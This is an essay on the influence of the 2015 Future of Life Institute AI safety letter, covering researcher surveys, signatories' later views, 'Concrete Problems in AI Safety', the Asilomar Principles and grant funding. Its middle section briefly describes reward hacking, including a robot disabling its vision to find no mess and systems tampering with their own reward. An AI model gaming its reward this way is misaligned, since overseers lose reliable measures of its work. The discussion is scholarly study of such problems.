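Repeated surveys are a better measure than anecdotes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare three rounds of a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and asked how much society should prioritise it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They also asked everyone who took the survey to estimate the likelihood of various long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, including "extremely bad" ones such as human extinction.

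| Round | Answers on priority | Want safety research prioritised more | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 5% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 5% |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between the last two rounds could easily be. If anything, the figures understate the change, because respondents were comparing with the current level of effort, which had probably grown. But the definition of safety research is nearly as broad as the letter's, and covers a biased hiring program as well as a rogue superintelligence. Researchers also became more willing to support work on safety without their typical estimate of the danger rising. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021),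 the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was only 2%, according to Grace and colleagues.

Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2016, 63% thought this problem was less valuable or much less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, a result Slate Star Codex highlighted. By 2023, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. In the same round, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. That view falls short of ridicule, but a student who raised the subject could still expect some condescension.

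The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had 4,260 respondents in the summer of 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise Grace's surveys for asking respondents to put a probability on extinction, which they say hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

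The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, and could not report the smaller worry on a question that allows only one answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the earlier surveys by saying that the invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace also puts the rival survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 round. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Grace ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

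Institutions have moved further than average opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the work of dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers, and of government representatives. Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities document, sit on its steering committee with Bengio. In 2015 they relied on a volunteer-run non-profit to circulate their list.

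### Other causes of the change

None of these surveys can show the letter's effect, because Grace's series began a year after it. The closest thing to a baseline is the 2012–13 survey of the most-cited researchers that Dafoe and Russell quoted. More than half of those who replied already saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome, so the letter cannot have introduced the idea to them. The sample was small, and people who took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply. Still, in a passage Alexander quotes, Russell said that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously.

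Even a bland letter could matter by showing researchers that others were willing to be publicly associated with the subject. A researcher who is privately worried but expects colleagues to laugh has a reason to keep quiet, and so do those colleagues if they are worried too. A public list of names could lead them to speak up without changing anyone's mind. This would explain the flat median and the rising support for safety research, but so would researchers having seen more AI systems go wrong.

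Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the strongest alternative explanation for the early period. It came out six months before the letter, and in 2016 Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell were still arguing about the book, not the letter. GiveWell recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one kind of AI risk. The letter's case for starting early was not new. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published the month before the letter, already included the argument that good outcomes would take several decades of research, as with climate change, even if smarter-than-human AI was not close. But many AI researchers felt free to dismiss Bostrom because he was a philosopher, and they couldn't dismiss Russell or the president of AAAI on that ground. The book probably supplied the argument and the letter some of the credibility, and each would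 have had less effect alone.

The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of progress in deep learning. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told Conn that he became interested in safety after working on neural networks at Baidu and Google, and did not mention the letter. A speech recogniser could be almost as good as a person on clear American speech but fail badly on an accent or background noise. Amodei had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study failures in the kind of systems people were building.

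Grace's figures don't fit the simpler version of the deep-learning explanation, in which researchers saw faster progress, expected human-level AI sooner, and so wanted more work on safety. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points, but the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, that year moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while support rose by only two points. ChatGPT cannot explain the larger rise, because the 2022 survey closed in early August, months before ChatGPT was released. The remaining possible explanations are the failures of existing systems, growing concern about bias and misuse, the grants and papers that followed the letter, and the arrival of younger researchers in a fast-growing field. The letter may have contributed through some of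 these, but the surveys cannot show how much. The roughly 300 applications to the 2015 grant programme are more direct evidence that researchers were willing to work on the subject, though both Musk's money and FLI's list of names attracted applicants.

Capable language models decisively changed the views of some of the most famous signatories. In April 2023 Bengio explained why he had signed FLI's call for a pause. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as saying that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. By his own account, then, his 2015 signature did not reflect the opinion he came to hold in 2023.

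### Where the signatories went

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Because the statement names the danger, signing it is much clearer evidence of a person's views than signing the 2015 letter. Hinton, who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, signed it, as did Bengio (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) and Hassabis (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites LeCun as an expert who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Dietterich told Scientific American that he declined to take part in Grace's 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective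 (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

Even the signatories who came to fear the same outcome disagreed about what to do. Hassabis continued to run Google DeepMind. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and in 2024 started a company called Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence, which the letter had avoided naming. Musk kept warning that AI endangered civilisation, but founded xAI to develop it. Bengio said in 2023 that he put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies developing the most advanced systems, one of which Hassabis runs.

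## Influence on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the Asilomar Principles and research funding

The signatories' later careers are poor evidence of what the letter achieved. Papers, conferences and grants are better evidence because people keep records of their citations, participants and budgets. The weakest connection is that something happened after the letter. A later document may also cite the letter, but a citation takes only one line. The connection is closer if the same people or money were behind both. The strongest claim is that the later event would not have happened, or would have turned out differently, without the letter.

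Documents can prove a citation or a shared funder, but a claim that the letter changed what people did always involves some guesswork about what they would otherwise have done. It is also easy to mistake an effect of the Puerto Rico conference for an effect of the letter, because FLI held the conference, published the letter and announced Musk's donation within two weeks.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

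*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out a research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of machine-learning systems. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects or reward hacking. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often (scalable oversight). The robot may also do harm because of how it learns, by trying something dangerous (safe exploration) or by carrying its habits into an unfamiliar setting (distributional shift).

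The priorities document came out about seventeen months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If Amodei and colleagues had taken their agenda from the document, each problem in their paper should have a counterpart there.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest passage in the priorities document |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no mess | The vacuum cleaner that dumps and re-collects dirt; capable systems that manipulate their own reward signals |
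| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | How learned concepts might fail in "radically new contexts" |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's phone because it cannot keep asking | Partial: applying human judgement "efficiently to the highest-value decisions" |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Loose: "domestic" goals of limited scope |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | None |

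Of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", only reward hacking and distributional shift have a clear counterpart in the Future of Life Institute's priorities document. Even these similarities do not prove borrowing, because both documents draw on older work. The vacuum cleaner example came from a textbook. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward, and they credit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with earlier work on that. The paper is also a poor match for the document's own priorities. Verification comes first among the document's computer-science headings, but Amodei and colleagues remark that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

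"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also goes much further into technical detail than the priorities document, which mentions "domestic" goals in a single phrase. Amodei and colleagues try to turn avoiding side effects into something a programmer could use. A designer could penalise a robot by *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This excludes changes the robot did not cause, but standing still is a bad baseline when stopping is itself dangerous, as it may be for a robot carrying a heavy box.

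Another option is to penalise the robot's potential influence, measured as empowerment, which is how precisely an agent's actions can control its future. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. The paper offers no finished solution, but a graduate student could start work from these pages more easily than from the priorities document.

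*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions the letter once, near the end, in a sentence under "Other Calls for Work on Safety" that quotes its line about reaping AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls. The next sentence says that the priorities document covers several other topics in addition to a "(briefer)" discussion of accidents. The paper's argument does not depend on either reference. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues criticize "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", but they are referring to scenarios about superintelligent agents, and the work they cite is Bostrom's book. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah makes the criticism more broadly, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". That could include the long-term half of the priorities document, though Olah does not name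 it.

The links through people and money are stronger. Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, had a grant from the 2015 grant programme and did only a minority of his work on the paper for other employers. He and another author, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter. Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review first-round applications to the same programme. The acknowledgements thank Krakovna, an FLI founder, for detailed feedback, and Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the priorities document, for helpful discussions.

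However, Amodei did not mention the letter when Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked him about the paper's origins in an FLI recording that Conn published in August 2016. He described the brittle speech recognisers he had worked on, and an incident in which Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature, and much of it predated recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to bring it together and to occupy a "middle space" between that work and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky about the far future. The recording was for FLI, so he had a good opportunity to credit the letter if he thought it had mattered.

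If the letter influenced the paper, it probably did so indirectly. Amodei and colleagues say that two informal pieces of writing by members of the group inspired parts of it: Christiano's blog on AI control and Steinhardt's June 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Steinhardt, then a PhD student, began by listing people and institutes that had recently discussed AI risk, including Russell, Horvitz, Dietterich and Musk, and mentioned the ten million dollars set aside for research. "Given this", he wrote, it would be useful for AI researchers to discuss the risks. He did not necessarily endorse the priorities document, but called it "a big step in the right direction".

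Part of the essay anticipates the problem of distributional shift. Steinhardt cites a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked similar. So the public discussion, to which the letter and Musk's money had contributed, gave Steinhardt a reason to write the essay, and the essay contributed to the paper. But he also mentions Bostrom's book, and the discussion would have taken place in some form without FLI.

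The letter and "Concrete Problems" are therefore connected by citation, people and money. The paper might have existed without the letter, since Amodei had his own reasons for writing it, but Christiano would plausibly have had less time for the work without the grant.

### The Asilomar conference and principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are much closer to the letter, because FLI organised both. CSER (2017) called the January 2017 conference at Asilomar a "sequel" to the one in Puerto Rico. FLI's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a working paper for the conference, has a summary that repeats the one in the priorities document almost word for word.

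The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the Asilomar Principles in several stages, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Its staff read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views in them on how to manage the technology, and condensed these into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all participants which versions they supported and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them accepted.

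Some of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) restate the letter. The first says that research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", much as the letter's signatories had wanted to move beyond techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". The second calls for funding for research on beneficial AI, including how to make systems "do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked". Most of the others cover how people should build and use AI, which the letter did not address. For example, they say that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly. The principles also say that an arms race in autonomous weapons "should be avoided", whereas the priorities document had only raised questions about such weapons.

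The last five principles concern "longer-term issues" and include topics the letter had left out. They refer to "catastrophic or existential risks", call for strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and say that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The wording again left room for disagreement, which may help explain why 90% of a mixed group agreed to this. Planning for risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can support the principle without acting on it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can also accept a condition on its development.

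Dan Weld, who had also signed the 2015 letter, agreed with the principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he told FLI it "bothers me" because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

The principles nevertheless found wide support. FLI's page now lists 5,720 signatures. An earlier count on the same page listed 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so about a third of the signatories at that point came from the field. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Bengio, Russell and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The resolution passed the state Senate unanimously,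 but it only stated the legislature's opinion and required nothing of developers. A later California Assembly committee analysis described a "virtually identical" measure, which suggests that legislators found the principles easy to endorse.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, say that the Asilomar Principles helped set the agenda for later statements on AI ethics, and that FLI quoted one of them in its 2023 call for a pause. They object that an invitation-only meeting let the people who develop a technology define the terms of public debate about it. They make the same criticism of the biologists' conference at Asilomar in 1975, and note that when many of its organisers met again 25 years later, the participants concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology.

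This objection also applies to the letter, whose first readers were guests at a closed conference. Blue and Hogan have less support for their claim that much of the 2017 meeting was about ways to circumvent regulation. The session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to "keep pace with AI".

The Asilomar Principles do not cite the letter, but they are clearly connected to it through a shared organiser, participants and text. They would probably have looked different, or not existed, if FLI's first conference and letter in early 2015 had failed to attract leading researchers. There is no good way to separate the letter's influence on the principles from the conference's.

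### Musk's donation and the 2015 grant programme

Musk's $10 million donation is the best candidate for something that would not have happened without the letter, because he gave its signatories as his reason. FLI's announcement of 15 January, reproduced by Siegel (2015) in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. According to the announcement, the donation was for "precisely this type of research".

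But the announcement does not show when Musk decided to donate, and people often give a public reason for a decision they have already made. CSER (2015) noted that the donation followed his participation in the Puerto Rico conference. He also sat on FLI's advisory board and had been warning about AI for months. He might well have given the money without the letter, though perhaps later or for a different purpose.

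The priorities document had a more definite role because FLI published it alongside its call for proposals, so applicants could use it as a guide to what FLI wanted to fund. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting a total of $100 million according to Krakovna's slides *AI Risk Why and How*. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in this first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million. In July 2015 FLI announced 37 projects, roughly one in eight of the applications, which received about 7% of the money requested.

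The projects covered nearly as wide a range of topics as the priorities document. Three teams studied how AI systems could learn people's preferences by observing them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied human control of weapons. A project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dealt with superintelligent systems. About £1 million went to institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and Oxford University said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the funding would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

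Open Philanthropy thought that without its grant, FLI would have been "very unlikely" to fund the extra projects, because Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million. He had also required FLI to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use money from the first year and leave a gap in the other two, so funding any short projects made it hard for FLI to spend the full amount. Open Philanthropy's grant filled such gaps. Open Philanthropy also thought it relatively likely that some of the 37 projects would have found money elsewhere, though it was "far from clear" that most would.

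Open Philanthropy described this as the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety. It was pleased with the quality of the proposals and with the review panel, but criticized parts of the process. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Others did not know whether to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15% limit on overheads. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which pushed budgets down and made a long application seem less worthwhile.

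Applicants from leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that this might also explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. It had not been able to ask the applicants. FLI's staff reviewed this account before publication, and Open Philanthropy had helped fund the programme it was assessing, so its praise deserves more caution than its criticism.

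The shortage of deep learning was a significant weakness, since deep learning was behind the recent progress in AI. A year later Amodei, who had read the first-round applications, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which called for safety research relevant to the newest machine-learning systems. He may have noticed the gap while reviewing, but he did not mention it in his account of the paper's origins.

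### Later funding

Funding after the first round is harder to trace to the letter. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy was already interested in AI risk before the letter, and its staff reviewed the letter only after the Puerto Rico conference. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and by January 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) had named it and Musk as examples of the donors who provided much of the money for work on advanced AI. In the same article, the institute argued that this money did not take funding from research on present harms, because such donors would have been unlikely to fund work that did not also apply to advanced systems. That is a fair answer about these donors' money, but it leaves open whether researchers' time was diverted.

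New university centres also followed the letter. By the time of the Asilomar conference, Cambridge had the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Huw Price, and Berkeley had the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell. Both men had signed the letter. This connects the letter to the centres but does not show that it persuaded their funders, who could have been responding to progress in AI instead.

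FLI's own grants are easier to trace. Its *Grantmaking work* page lists 34 grants from the 2015 programme, three fewer than FLI announced, and ten from a second AI safety programme in 2018. In 2021 FLI announced $25 million for reducing existential risk, from AI and other sources, and began to fund doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI safety. The page lists eight grants for 2025, and the latest deadline for its technical postdoctoral fellowships was in January 2026. The 2015 programme gave FLI experience of running grant competitions, which probably made the later ones easier. By the 2020s, though, donors were worried about much more capable AI systems, and the 2015 letter is unlikely to have been a main reason for their gifts.
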